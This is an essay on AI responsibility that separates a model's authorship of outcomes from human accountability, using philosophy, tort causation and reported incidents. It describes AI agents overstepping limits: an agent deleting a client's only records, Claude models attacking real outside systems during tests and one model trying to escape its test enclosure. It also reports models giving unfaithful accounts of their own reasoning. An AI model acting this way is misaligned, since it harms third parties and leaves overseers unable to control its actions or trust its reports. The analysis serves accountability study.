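# Separating causal credit from accountability for what capable AI systems do

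## Two senses of responsibility, and what the law means by a cause

Responsibility for what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does includes both who or what produced the outcome and who must answer for it, and the two are easy to confuse. Philosophers and lawyers separated them long before AI existed, to deal with employees, children and people with terrible upbringings. The distinction matters for AI because companies now run models as agents, which are programs that take a goal in ordinary language, choose the steps towards it and carry them out on real files and equipment. The split view holds that a model can be the author of an outcome, meaning that its own choices best explain the form the outcome took, while people are accountable for it. Rival views hold either that the author and the accountable party must be the same, or that people cannot fairly be held accountable for what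 they did not author.

Suppose a contract laboratory, which develops drugs for other companies, runs such an agent. A developer built and trained the model. The laboratory is the deployer, the firm that uses the model. The overseer is a staff chemist who reads the log of the agent's actions each evening. On Monday the director gives the agent the goal of finding a better drug candidate for the kidney programme while staying within the month's budget for computing and storage.

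In one version of the story, the agent goes back to a family of compounds that the chemists dropped six years ago. It finds that the bad toxicity readings came from a contaminated batch, proposes a small change to one molecule and books time on the synthesis robot. By Friday the laboratory has the best candidate in the programme's history. In the other version, the agent runs short of storage on Wednesday, wrongly classes a folder of old files as a duplicate and deletes it, destroying the only copy of another client's trial records.

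One sense of responsibility concerns who produced the outcome, and the other concerns who answers for it. In both versions there is good reason to say that the agent produced the outcome, because the director's instruction left many ways of carrying it out and the agent chose the abandoned compounds in one version and the folder in the other. The client whose records are gone will write to the laboratory, because a laboratory can explain itself, apologise and pay. In the happier version nobody talks about who answers for the outcome, but somebody still has to receive the bonus, the patent and the place in a paper's list of authors.

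### Four uses of one word

The difference is hard to see in ordinary English because "responsible" is used for both questions, and for others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the word's range with a story about a drunken sea captain. Karin Boxer quotes it in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* and identifies the four uses that Hart distinguished. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety (role-responsibility). He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite rumours that he was insane (capacity-responsibility). Courts found him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths (liability-responsibility, legal and moral).

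The captain said that the exceptional winter storms were responsible for the wreck. He may have been wrong about the facts, but he used the word correctly. As Boxer points out, storms, animals, events and states of affairs can all be responsible for things in the causal sense. She also cites Hart's remark about tense. We say that a living person *was* responsible for the wreck when we mean that he caused it, and that he *is* responsible for it when we mean that he is liable.

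All four uses of "responsibility" apply in the laboratory. The overseer has a role. Hart defined roles broadly enough to include two friends on a mountain who agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps. His best guess was that we keep the word "responsibilities" for duties "requiring care or attention over a protracted period of time", and reading a log every evening fits that well. The agent was causally responsible for the missing folder. The client's lawyers will want to establish liability. Capacity, roughly the ability to appreciate reasons and act on them, is what people dispute when they ask whether a model could be a responsible agent at all.

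Causal responsibility requires the least of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates this with a young child, who can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility, and with an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She clearly caused the explosion, but whether she is blameworthy for it is very much open to doubt.

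### Watson's two faces

Hart's list leaves out a kind of responsibility that involves more than causing an outcome but less than being liable for it. Gary Watson described it in his 1996 paper "Two Faces of Responsibility", the source of much of the split view's vocabulary.

Watson was answering Susan Wolf, who had criticised "real self" views, on which a person is responsible for conduct that comes from her own values. Such views explain why we excuse people who act under hypnosis or compulsion, since their values don't determine what they do. But on these views it doesn't matter where the values came from. A man whose values are the product of a brutal childhood acts from his real self as much as anybody does, and Wolf thought it superficial to call him responsible on that ground alone. On her account, deeper responsibility requires the ability to form one's values in the light of what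 is true and good.

Watson's reply was that Wolf had hold of two things. One is attributability: an act belongs to an agent because it expresses the agent's own aims, values or judgment. The other is accountability: other people may rightly make demands on the agent and respond with blame or sanctions when the agent fails to meet them. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, puts the contrast compactly. Attributability is a matter of whether the action expresses who someone is and where she stands on questions of value, and accountability is a matter of whether sanctions, or benefits, are fairly applied to her because of it. (The mention of benefits is easy to pass over, but the bonus and the patent in the laboratory fall under it.)

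Watson had several reasons for keeping the two senses apart. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a philosophy student's notes on the paper with long extracts, sets them out. The simplest comes from an example of Peter van Inwagen's, in which a colleague denies that anyone is morally responsible and then calls somebody's behaviour "shoddy". Van Inwagen thought the colleague had contradicted himself, but Watson thought he need not have. Calling conduct shoddy means finding a fault in the person that shows in what he did, and one can do that without holding that he deserves any adverse treatment. The colleague would be inconsistent only if he denied responsibility in every sense, because finding the fault already ascribes one sort of responsibility.

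A weightier reason is fairness. Sanctions take something from people, sometimes their liberty, and Watson's principle is that imposing them is unfair unless the person had a reasonable opportunity to avoid them. This is why control matters for sanctions. Judging someone cruel or generous imposes nothing on them, so it does not have to meet this condition. Control bears on attributability only indirectly, because its absence may be a sign that the conduct was not really the agent's own.

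The distinction also explains why many people have divided reactions to criminals with appalling life histories. The cruelty of the crime is the man's own and reflects what he values. But we hesitate over how much to blame him, and Watson's explanation is that his circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for the standards in question. On this account, we have no doubt that the act was his, but we are unsure whether we may fairly make him suffer for it.

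The student who wrote the notes is not persuaded, and one of the student's doubts is a good one. We blame the dead, who feel nothing, so blaming them can hardly be a sanction. An account of accountability that starts from the fairness of sanctions has trouble explaining this blame. A larger disagreement comes from philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under "attributionism". They hold that whatever makes an act attributable to someone is already enough to make that person accountable for it. If they are right, a model whose acts truly expressed its own values would itself be open to blame, and the part of the split view that concerns the model would become unstable.

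Watson's distinction gives the split view less support than it may seem to need, because he separated two questions about one person. He wrote that accountability blame "is a response to the faults identified in aretaic blame", where "aretaic" means concerned with virtues and vices. The person who faces the response is the one who has the fault, so his distinction does not justify blaming a laboratory for a fault that shows in a model.

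### Giving reasons, and to whom

David Shoemaker thought two senses were too few, and in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) he added answerability, the sense in which someone can be asked for the reasons behind an act or decision. For him, judgments of attributability respond to a person's character, judgments of answerability to her evaluations of reasons, and judgments of accountability to her regard for other people. An attitude can be attributable to someone without her being answerable for it. For example, a mother may still love a son who has turned out to be a serial killer, even though she thinks he is worthless. Her love is attributable to her because it reflects much of who she is, but Shoemaker thinks it is pointless to demand that she justify it, because it isn't based on a judgment about reasons.

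Shoemaker uses a married couple, George and Martha, to distinguish answerability from accountability. In one story, George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed in him. In the other, she finds out that he has been having affairs and attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker takes the disappointment as a response to George's poor judgment, and the attack as a sanction for breaking the basic terms of a marriage.

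Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply under the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. If Martha loses patience in the carnation story and shouts at George, he is still the same man doing the same thing, so it would be odd if her shouting changed the kind of responsibility he bears. Smith also objects that Shoemaker's test for attributability lets in too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a sufferer feels and does, yet nobody who knows about the condition calls the sufferer a coward for staying indoors. Smith says this is because the sufferer is not answerable for it. She admits that examples will not settle whether a mother's love rests on reasons. Her point about George seems harder to rebut, at least if the kind of responsibility someone bears is meant to be a fact about that person.

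The useful part of Smith's paper for thinking about a model is her test, that being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. "Why are you so short?" can only ask for an explanation, since nobody chose their height for a reason. It is unclear which kind of question "Why did you delete the folder?" is when put to the laboratory's agent. The agent will certainly answer, probably in the form of a justification, that the files looked like duplicates and the budget was nearly gone. It is much less certain that this answer describes what led to the deletion.

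Someone also has to make the demand for reasons. *Holding others responsible*, by Coleen Macnamara, quotes Watson's statement that responsibility "is a triadic relationship", in which someone is responsible *to* others *for* something. Mark Bovens, who writes on public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which corresponds to Watson's "others". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgment. Courts, regulators and clients with a contract are all forums. The definition leaves open whether the actor deserves praise or blame.

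Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, apply Bovens to AI and conclude that a model cannot be the actor because it lacks legal personhood. They treat it instead as a "proxy actor", whose stated reasons an auditor can read and trace back to the data and design choices behind them. They acknowledge that these reasons may not be faithful to the process that produced the behaviour, but argue that a forum judges the explanation it receives and not the actor's hidden workings. This fairly describes committees and courts, but a committee that catches a human official in a false explanation can reprimand that official, while with a proxy it has to find the people behind it.

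### When someone else pays

None of the senses so far covers the most familiar case in which one party acts and another pays. A nine-year-old who is angry with the neighbour throws a stone through the neighbour's greenhouse. The act and the temper behind it are the child's, but the parent pays for the glass. Most parents would pay even if they had supervised the child well and the child had just had a bad minute, and most neighbours would expect them to. Nobody concludes from the payment that the parent is spiteful. A neighbour who wanted to know why it happened would need to ask the child, because the parent can answer only for the supervision.

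Scanlon's terms for this distinction are attributive and substantive responsibility. Ewing, writing on tort law (the law of civil wrongs, under which people sue for damages), explains that attributive responsibility covers whatever a person may rightly be morally evaluated for, which makes it close to Watson's attributability. Substantive responsibility covers what a person owes to others. The parent has substantive responsibility for the greenhouse but no attributive responsibility for the stone. Ewing classes tort liability as substantive, which seems right, since a court can decide who owes what without judging anyone's character.

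Scanlon's justification for placing such burdens on people relies on opportunity. Someone who had a good enough chance to avoid an outcome has little ground to complain about bearing the burden of it. This resembles Watson's principle about sanctions, but it doesn't depend on whose values the act expressed. In the laboratory, the director could have paid for backups and could have withheld permission to delete. Those facts make it reasonable to have the laboratory pay for the loss, whatever turns out to be true of the model. Where nobody had a fair chance to prevent the harm, the argument is weaker, and some writers speak of a responsibility gap.

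So accountability, in the broad sense, covers two different things, costs and blame. Someone other than the person who acted can be made to bear the costs, as when a parent pays for damage a child did, but blame is harder to transfer. We can blame parents who supervise poorly for their own conduct, but it would be strange to blame them for the child's spite.

### What lawyers mean by a cause

A court would approach the deleted records differently, starting with causation. It has three notions of causation to work with, and one accident can illustrate them all. A café owner leaves the cellar hatch open on the pavement, and a woman on her way to work falls in and breaks her leg.

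A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Had the owner shut the hatch, the woman would have walked on, so leaving it open was a but-for cause of her broken leg. So were her missing the bus that morning and the birth of the owner's grandmother. The test counts a huge number of events as causes, but occasionally it excludes too much. If two careless people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have burned down alone, neither fire is a but-for cause, yet courts hold both people liable. The deleted folder has many but-for causes, including the agent's choice, the director's budget, the permission to delete, the missing backup, and the developer's decision to release the model.

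A proximate cause is a but-for cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to support liability. American courts most often ask whether the harm was foreseeable. A broken leg is a foreseeable result of an open hatch. But suppose the woman's firm also lost a contract because her injury made her miss a meeting. The open hatch was a but-for cause of that loss too, but the firm would be unlikely to recover it from the café. This limit on liability has little to do with physical nearness in the chain of events, and arguably little to do with causation. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose Restatements set out the law for judges, made this point in 2010 and proposed "scope of liability" as a better name for the doctrine.

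A superseding cause is a later event or act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability for the harm. Suppose lightning strikes the woman as paramedics wheel her to the ambulance. She would not have been outside but for the hatch, yet the café owner will not have to pay for her burns. A later human act can also be a superseding cause. Courts have tests for deciding when it is, and lawyers have begun trying to apply them to the choices of AI systems.

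Causation alone seldom determines who must pay for harm. Under negligence, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they are liable even if they took reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, they are liable for someone else's wrong because of their relationship to that person, as an employer is for an employee's wrong.

The role of causation varies between legal rules. A client who sues the laboratory in negligence must prove causation, a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and damage that is not too remote. Someone injured by a defective product can often win by showing that the product caused the injury. An insurer pays under its contract for losses it did nothing to cause. The law has long made people pay for harm they did not cause, so the split view would not be new in that respect. Making someone pay when no other human did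 wrong might be new, since an employer who pays for a driver's running a red light is paying for a human's wrongdoing.

### A storm is not an author

Saying that a model produced something gives it causal credit, which is recognition that a person or system produced an outcome, good or bad. This leaves open who must answer for the outcome. A storm can have causal credit for sinking a ship, but the sinking doesn't express anything, because a storm doesn't care about or decide anything.

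Watson answered a version of this worry about people. The objection, which goes back to Christian Crusius in 1744, is that tracing a bad act to a fault in someone's character is no different in kind from tracing a bad effect to an imperfection in a thing, such as a bridge's collapse to a cracked girder. Watson disagreed. He wrote that the relation between a person and her conduct is "not (just) causal but executive and expressive". She adopts an end, takes a stand on it and is ready to defend it, and a girder does none of these things.

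The laboratory's agent falls somewhere between the girder and the person. It picked one family of compounds out of many, and the old toxicity readings influenced its choice. Had the laboratory used a different model, it might have ended up with a different molecule, or its client's records might still be intact. The agent is therefore the author of the result in the limited sense that its choices best explain the form the result took. Attributability also requires that those choices express aims, values or judgment that are the model's own.

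Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of three small models, of 9 to 12 billion parameters, on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, either as written or inverted. They then tested the models on 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner, and must either conceal it or reveal it. Training on the inverted rules moved the models' usual reasons away from safety and towards self-interest. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a deployer places before a conversation, could suppress or bring out that pattern.

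The training result need not count against a model's authorship. On a real-self view, values that come from training are no worse off than values that come from childhood, and Wolf objected to this indifference to origins. The effect of the prompt is harder to reconcile with authorship. If a few lines of instruction can swap one set of reasons for another, the case begins to look like hypnosis, which Watson too regarded as undermining attributability. But these were small models choosing between two written options, so their pliability is weak evidence about the much larger systems that companies now run as agents.

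Can a model be an author in the stronger sense, so that the find or the deletion is attributable to it and not merely caused by it? The examples of the parent and the insurer suggest that accountability for costs depends very little on the answer. Blame is harder, because if the attributionists are right, a model that was an author in this sense would itself be open to blame, whatever the laboratory also had to answer for.

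## The view that the model is the author and people answer for the result

When the parent pays for the greenhouse the child broke, nobody doubts that the child threw the stone. Defenders of the split view likewise want to say that the laboratory's agent is the author of what it did and that the people around it answer for the result. They can argue that this describes events accurately, that people already answer for many things they did not author, and that victims would otherwise have nobody to claim from. These arguments support different parts of the view, and each has its own weak point.

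### Who chose the means

When people set only a goal, the model's choice of means often explains most of what happens. Nothing in the director's instruction explains why the agent deleted one folder and not the one beside it. Another director who gave the same instruction would probably have lost the same records, but another model might have kept them. If the director had named the folder and ordered its deletion, that order would explain the loss, and the agent would hardly be its author. Authorship therefore comes in degrees, and a model has more of it when its instructions leave more for it to decide.

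*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes a test that came close to swapping the model while keeping the task. Anthropic put eight of its Claude models through the same simulated security exercise and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The share was 12% for one model and 82% for another. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that the test may not rank the models precisely. Still, a gap of 70 points is hard to attribute to the exercise.

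Training made the model what it is, and it explains why the model tends to do certain sorts of things in thousands of workplaces at once. But it doesn't explain the loss of this folder, which nobody at the developer had heard of. The case for calling the developer the real author is stronger where the developer knew about a tendency and released the model anyway. In that case, though, the developer has a fault of its own to answer for, which is consistent with the split view.

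### Answering for what someone else did

An accurate description of who chose what isn't enough to decide who should be accountable, so the split view needs grounds for accountability other than authorship. In ordinary life, people answer for things because of their role, because they benefit from an activity, because they created a risk, or because they could have prevented the harm.

An employer answers for its employees' mistakes mainly because it benefits from their work and creates the risk of harm. If a courier firm's driver carelessly reverses into a garden wall, the firm pays, even if it hired and trained the driver well. The usual justifications are that the firm profits from the deliveries, put the van on the road, and controls the schedules and training that affect how likely accidents are. None of these reasons implies that the firm itself did the driving. The laboratory resembles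 the firm in all these respects, but the wall's owner could also sue the driver as a wrongdoer, which isn't possible with a model.

Parents don't profit from their children's bad behaviour and often have no warning of it. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being a parent. This expectation comes almost entirely from their role as parents, and it is a moral one that doesn't depend on what a court would order.

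The laboratory's position is closest to that of an animal's keeper. Suppose a farmer's cows get through a sound fence and flatten the neighbour's crop. As Goetze notes, the law sometimes holds owners strictly liable for damage by their livestock or pets. No human need have done anything wrong, so making someone pay is less novel than the employer's example suggests. The farmer chose to keep cows, sells the milk and can build a higher fence. But a farmer can also prepare for almost everything a cow might do, which is harder with AI models because more capable ones replace them every few months.

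In these examples, most of the grounds for accountability apply to a single party, but in the laboratory case they apply to several. The laboratory gets most of the benefit. Its director created a risk by giving the agent permission to delete files, and the developer created another by releasing a model prone to such mistakes. The chemist who oversees the agent has the relevant role but reads the log in the evening, hours after the deletion. The precedents show that someone other than the author can fairly be held accountable, but not which of these parties it should be.

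### Someone to claim from

The client whose records are gone can't get compensation from the model, which owns nothing. Holding only authors accountable would be perverse, because the client would be worse off the more freely the agent had acted, and the laboratory could protect itself by giving vaguer instructions. Goetze adds that people who have been harmed need somebody to step forward, partly for practical help and partly because harm that nobody answers for leaves "something important unfinished".

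A victim's need doesn't determine who should meet it, though. A public fund paid for by a levy on AI companies could compensate the client as well as the laboratory could, although it couldn't explain why there was no backup. If the laboratory should pay, the reason must be its role, its benefit, the risk it created or its power to prevent the loss. Goetze similarly objects that strict liability can make somebody accountable but gives no guidance on how to judge that person morally, and has no counterpart for praise.

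### Goetze on moral entanglement

Goetze wants to explain why the people who build autonomous systems should answer for the harm those systems do, even if nobody is to blame. The argument starts from the usual conditions for blame, which are that a person caused the harm, had some control over whether it happened, and knew or should have known that it might happen.

Suppose an armed drone mistakes a village for an enemy compound and kills a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The main cause is the drone's own processing. But Goetze holds that such systems have no intentions and no grasp of moral reasons, so blaming one would be only for show, like Xerxes whipping the sea. The people who designed, bought and launched the drone all contributed, but in large teams, at a distance, and often unable to predict what it would do. Goetze accepts that there may be no human to blame.

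We already hold people responsible in another way, which Goetze calls vicarious responsibility. The parents in the gravy story have it, and so does someone who apologises for a bigoted relative. Both are cases of moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear how far a person's own agency is involved in someone else's behaviour. The parents' past choices have shaped the child who pours the gravy, even though the child acts alone. People can even be entangled with their own past selves, like Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own and will go on wondering what he could have done differently.

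Entanglement gives a person reasons to take responsibility, which means taking on some of the duties that a person at fault would have. She may have to apologise, offer compensation, explain what happened or change how she works. These reasons are stronger when the connection is more important to her identity. Being a parent is usually central to who someone is, so a parent who refuses to answer for a child may commit a further wrong. A citizen whose country commits war crimes usually has weaker reasons to answer for them.

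Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, design the rewards and decide when training is finished. Their intentions are therefore part of the system even where it learned the details for itself. Goetze thinks their profession matters too, since they are best placed to foresee harm and correct it. When a system does good, the same connection entitles them to "something akin to praise", such as we give the owner of a dog that rescues a stranger. (This is less than scientific authorship, and may be less than many developers want.)

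Unlike Watson, Goetze gives a reason why one party can acquire duties from another's conduct. But if entanglement is measured by identity, an engineer who regards the work as just a job would, oddly, seem to owe victims less than a colleague who sees it as part of who they are, unless professional duty makes up the difference. Goetze's account is also in tension with the split view. Entanglement depends on it being unclear where the developer's agency ends and the system's begins. On the split view, the model chose the means, and the more confidently we say so, the less entangled the developer appears to be.

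### Kiener on having too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2024) that too many people will be responsible for what AI does, and that the difficulty lies in dealing with them all. He agrees that AI creates a serious problem about responsibility but thinks that most writers have misdescribed it as a responsibility gap.

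Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. She needn't have been at fault. Williams's lorry driver is answerable because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. The child's family can ask him to account for what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best. He escapes blame if he shows that he took care, which distinguishes this kind of answerability from strict liability.

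To explain why even a faultless driver owes something to the family of the person he killed, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that reasons don't disappear when we fail to do what they require. If I had good reason to take my children to the beach today and didn't, I now have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. The driver had reason not to hit anyone. The next best thing he can do now is to face the family, and shrugging off the death as bad luck would disrespect them. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

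Kiener's AI example involves an engineer, Carol, whose software speeds a car up whenever the road looks clear, and an owner, Dan, who has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. One foggy day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the tyres don't have enough grip for the extra speed, and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener accepts that Carol's and Dan's degrees of responsibility depend on how much each contributed, but holds that both are answerable for the whole crash, because a person either is answerable for something or isn't. The size of a contribution may affect whom the victims should ask first and how pressing the duty to reply is, but even someone who contributed little has that duty.

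Once we add the testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants, there are too many people to question, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. The suggested solution is for some of them to volunteer to take responsibility. Someone who does this gives others permission to hold her answerable, so they don't wrong her when they do.

The laboratory's client would gain a lot from this, since the director, the chemist and the developer's engineers would all owe it an explanation, but it would not learn who has to pay. Kiener's examples also leave out the case that matters most to the split view, in which a system considers several courses of action and adopts one. Carol's software only misreads the fog. If a model's choice could break the connection between Carol's work and the crash, she would no longer count as having contributed to it, and fewer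 people would owe an explanation.

### Does a model meet Watson's standard?

Goetze's and Kiener's accounts require only that the model be a cause. A defender of the split view who wants to attribute the model's acts to it must show that it is more than a cause. The Fourth Heaven quotes Watson's claim that to appraise attributable conduct is to appraise "the individual as an adopter of ends". Stable dispositions, sensitivity to reasons and consistent choices across similar cases would be evidence that a model can be such an individual. It would be evidence against this if other people had installed the model's values, if the model had no stake in the outcome, or if it couldn't give a reliable account of why it acted.

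Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. The prompts described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In July, Anthropic had judged the three incidents it then knew of to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September it withdrew that judgment. It found biased reasoning, in which models explained away signs that their targets were real, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also called one model's assessment of its situation "negligent".

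There is fair evidence that models have stable dispositions. Anthropic intends to produce them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the company's description of the character it wants its models to have, prefer "cultivating good values and judgment" to strict rules, and hope that the model will agree with their reasons. The resulting dispositions are not always the intended ones. Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, also tried to get out of its test enclosure in 59% of simulated coding tasks that had nothing to do with security, while its successor never did. A tendency that appears in different kinds of work and varies from model to model looks something like a character trait.

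The evidence on how models respond to reasons is mixed. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was less responsive to added evidence. When researchers added signs that its surroundings were real, just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted stayed at about 45%. It gave up its original route only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the system was live.

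The models do worst on consistency. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that an internal research model had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack without prompting. The researchers later restarted this model many times from the same point, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If we learned that a woman who had once spared a rival would nearly always have attacked him in the same circumstances, we would hesitate to call her merciful. By the same reasoning, we may be able to attribute the attack to the model, but not the decision to stop. Anthropic points out, however, that a small chance of stopping at each step could still make it likely that the model stops eventually.

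On real-self views, it doesn't matter where an agent's values came from, so the fact that training installed a model's values is a weaker objection to attributability than it may seem. But a developer can compare two versions of a model and choose one, which a parent can't do with a child. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company chose it. In September the company called leaving them out "a mistake". The recklessness may still have been the model's own, but particular people had a say in how reckless the model would be.

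The models' lack of a stake seems to me a more serious obstacle. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, so the models had adopted means to someone else's end. Human employees do this too, and a courier who speeds to meet her firm's schedule is still reckless. But she could lose her job or get hurt, and she has decided that the schedule is worth the danger. Nobody has shown that the models had anything at risk in this way.

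Doubts about the model's self-knowledge are well supported. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the model's evidence one piece at a time, classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. When it admitted under questioning that it might be causing real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in 7%. Such answers are poor evidence of why it acted, which matters if we want the model to be answerable. This matters less for attributability, because people's actions are still their own when they deceive themselves, and motivated reasoning can itself be a fault in the reasoner. In *Two faces of responsibility for beliefs*, Luvisotto defends the idea that beliefs can be attributable to us in a way that is a real form of responsibility and doesn't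 reduce to accountability.

On balance, today's models meet part of Watson's standard. Calling Mythos 5 reckless tells us something true about how it will behave in other situations, which is more than we learn by calling a storm violent. It is much more doubtful that the model adopts ends, takes a stand on them and would defend them. Anthropic's use of the word "reckless" doesn't settle the question, because the company defined recklessness as a propensity, and a thing can have a propensity without being responsible for it.

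### What Anthropic accepted as its own fault

Anthropic, which called its models reckless, also listed many human failures. It described the configuration error as the "proximate cause" of the incidents, apparently in the everyday sense of the immediate trigger. The error was in an environment that an outside partner had built, and Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two firms. In July the company said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It acknowledged that both firms could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the test records more thoroughly, and that the prompts had not limited where the models could search.

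In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, that its monitoring had missed especially outside evaluations, and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks. In September, the company added that its audits before release had failed to reveal how badly the models might behave, and that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

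Between July and September, Anthropic judged its models more harshly and admitted more faults of its own. The split view would lead us to expect this, since on that view blaming the model's conduct does not reduce what people must answer for. A later case suggests that the open connection did not fully explain the models' behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which a British government institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and Mythos 5 still went beyond what the testers had authorized in nine of 43 runs.

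A company's verdict on itself supports only limited conclusions. Anthropic arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the four incidents, but Anthropic chose which faults to list. The words "as if" also matter because they come from the blameless post-mortem, an engineering custom in which a team looks for what to fix and avoids asking whom to punish. The company notified the organisations it could reach and worked with them on repairs, which is part of what Goetze would ask for. Still, admitting a fault is very different from being penalised for it by a court or regulator.

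### When the author becomes too independent

The examples that make the split view attractive also reveal its main internal difficulty. In families, accountability for another's acts tends to fade as the other becomes a better candidate for authorship. The farmer answers for everything the cows do, and nobody thinks a cow's decision changes that. Parents answer for a small child in nearly the same way, but their burden shrinks as the child grows up and becomes more fully the author of what she does. Goetze thinks we might expect the parents of an adult who commits a violent crime to express remorse or offer some explanation, but few people would expect them to serve part of the sentence.

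The split view holds that the model is a real author and that the people behind it remain fully accountable. But if the model's choice explains the outcome as well as an adult's choice would, the laboratory may argue, as an adult's parents do, that somebody else decided. Lawyers call this the problem of superseding cause, and a California statute, AB 316, addresses it.

Employer liability is the most helpful precedent, because a driver is an adult and the full author of his actions, yet the firm still pays for the harm he causes. The firm answers for sending him out, in its own interest, on risky work. An AI agent's independence can strengthen this argument, since a laboratory that gives the agent a wide choice of means and the power to delete files takes a larger risk than one that approves every step. But the argument justifies making people cover the costs better than it justifies blaming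 them. It also assumes that they had a fair opportunity to prevent the harm, and some had more opportunity than others. Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 before choosing between them, so it can hardly claim that it had no part in the model's character. A laboratory that rents a finished model and cannot inspect how the developer trained it could make that claim more fairly, though it would still have to explain the missing backup.

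## The views that author and answerable party must be the same: the model as tool, the model as legal person

A laboratory that rents a finished model can naturally complain that the split view makes it answer for a choice it didn't make. This complaint can't arise under two rival views, because both hold that whoever answers for an outcome should be its author. On the tool view, people are always both the author and the answerable party, because a model is an instrument and whatever it does is done by the people who built it or put it to use. On the personhood view, some systems are independent enough to be authors in their own right and should answer for what they do.

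### Ferguson and the hammer

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, holds the tool view. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) describes his response at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 to a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Ferguson said that as long as he was chairman he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and he rejected the idea that agents break loose or have wills of their own. He said that in many of the cases where companies had announced an escape, the audit trails (the records of what a system was told and what it did) showed that somebody had told the system to do what it did. He mentioned an internet joke about a man who tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does.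 Ferguson thinks the person who should suffer the consequences is "the man who wielded the hammer".

Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads Ferguson as also saying that companies talk about agents as if they were people to escape liability for outcomes the companies caused. If the FTC acts on this view, companies will need logs that show who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. The agency has reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports Ferguson's remarks.

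The suspicion is reasonable, since "the agent went rogue" is a very convenient explanation for a company. Ferguson's claim about the audit trails is harder to accept as it stands, because whether an agent did as it was told can depend on how we describe its actions. In Anthropic's four incidents, people had told the models to attack a simulated target, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. Mythos 5 also went beyond what its British testers had authorised, which a tool such as a hammer does not do.

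### What a toolmaker has to know

The maker of a tool and its user are often different people, and Ferguson had earlier distinguished between them. In 2024, when he was still an ordinary commissioner, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sold more than 40 AI writing tools. One of them drafted product reviews from a few keywords. The Commission alleged that the drafts contained specific details the user had never supplied, and that Rytr was therefore giving customers the means to deceive the public. Rytr settled by promising not to offer such a tool again.

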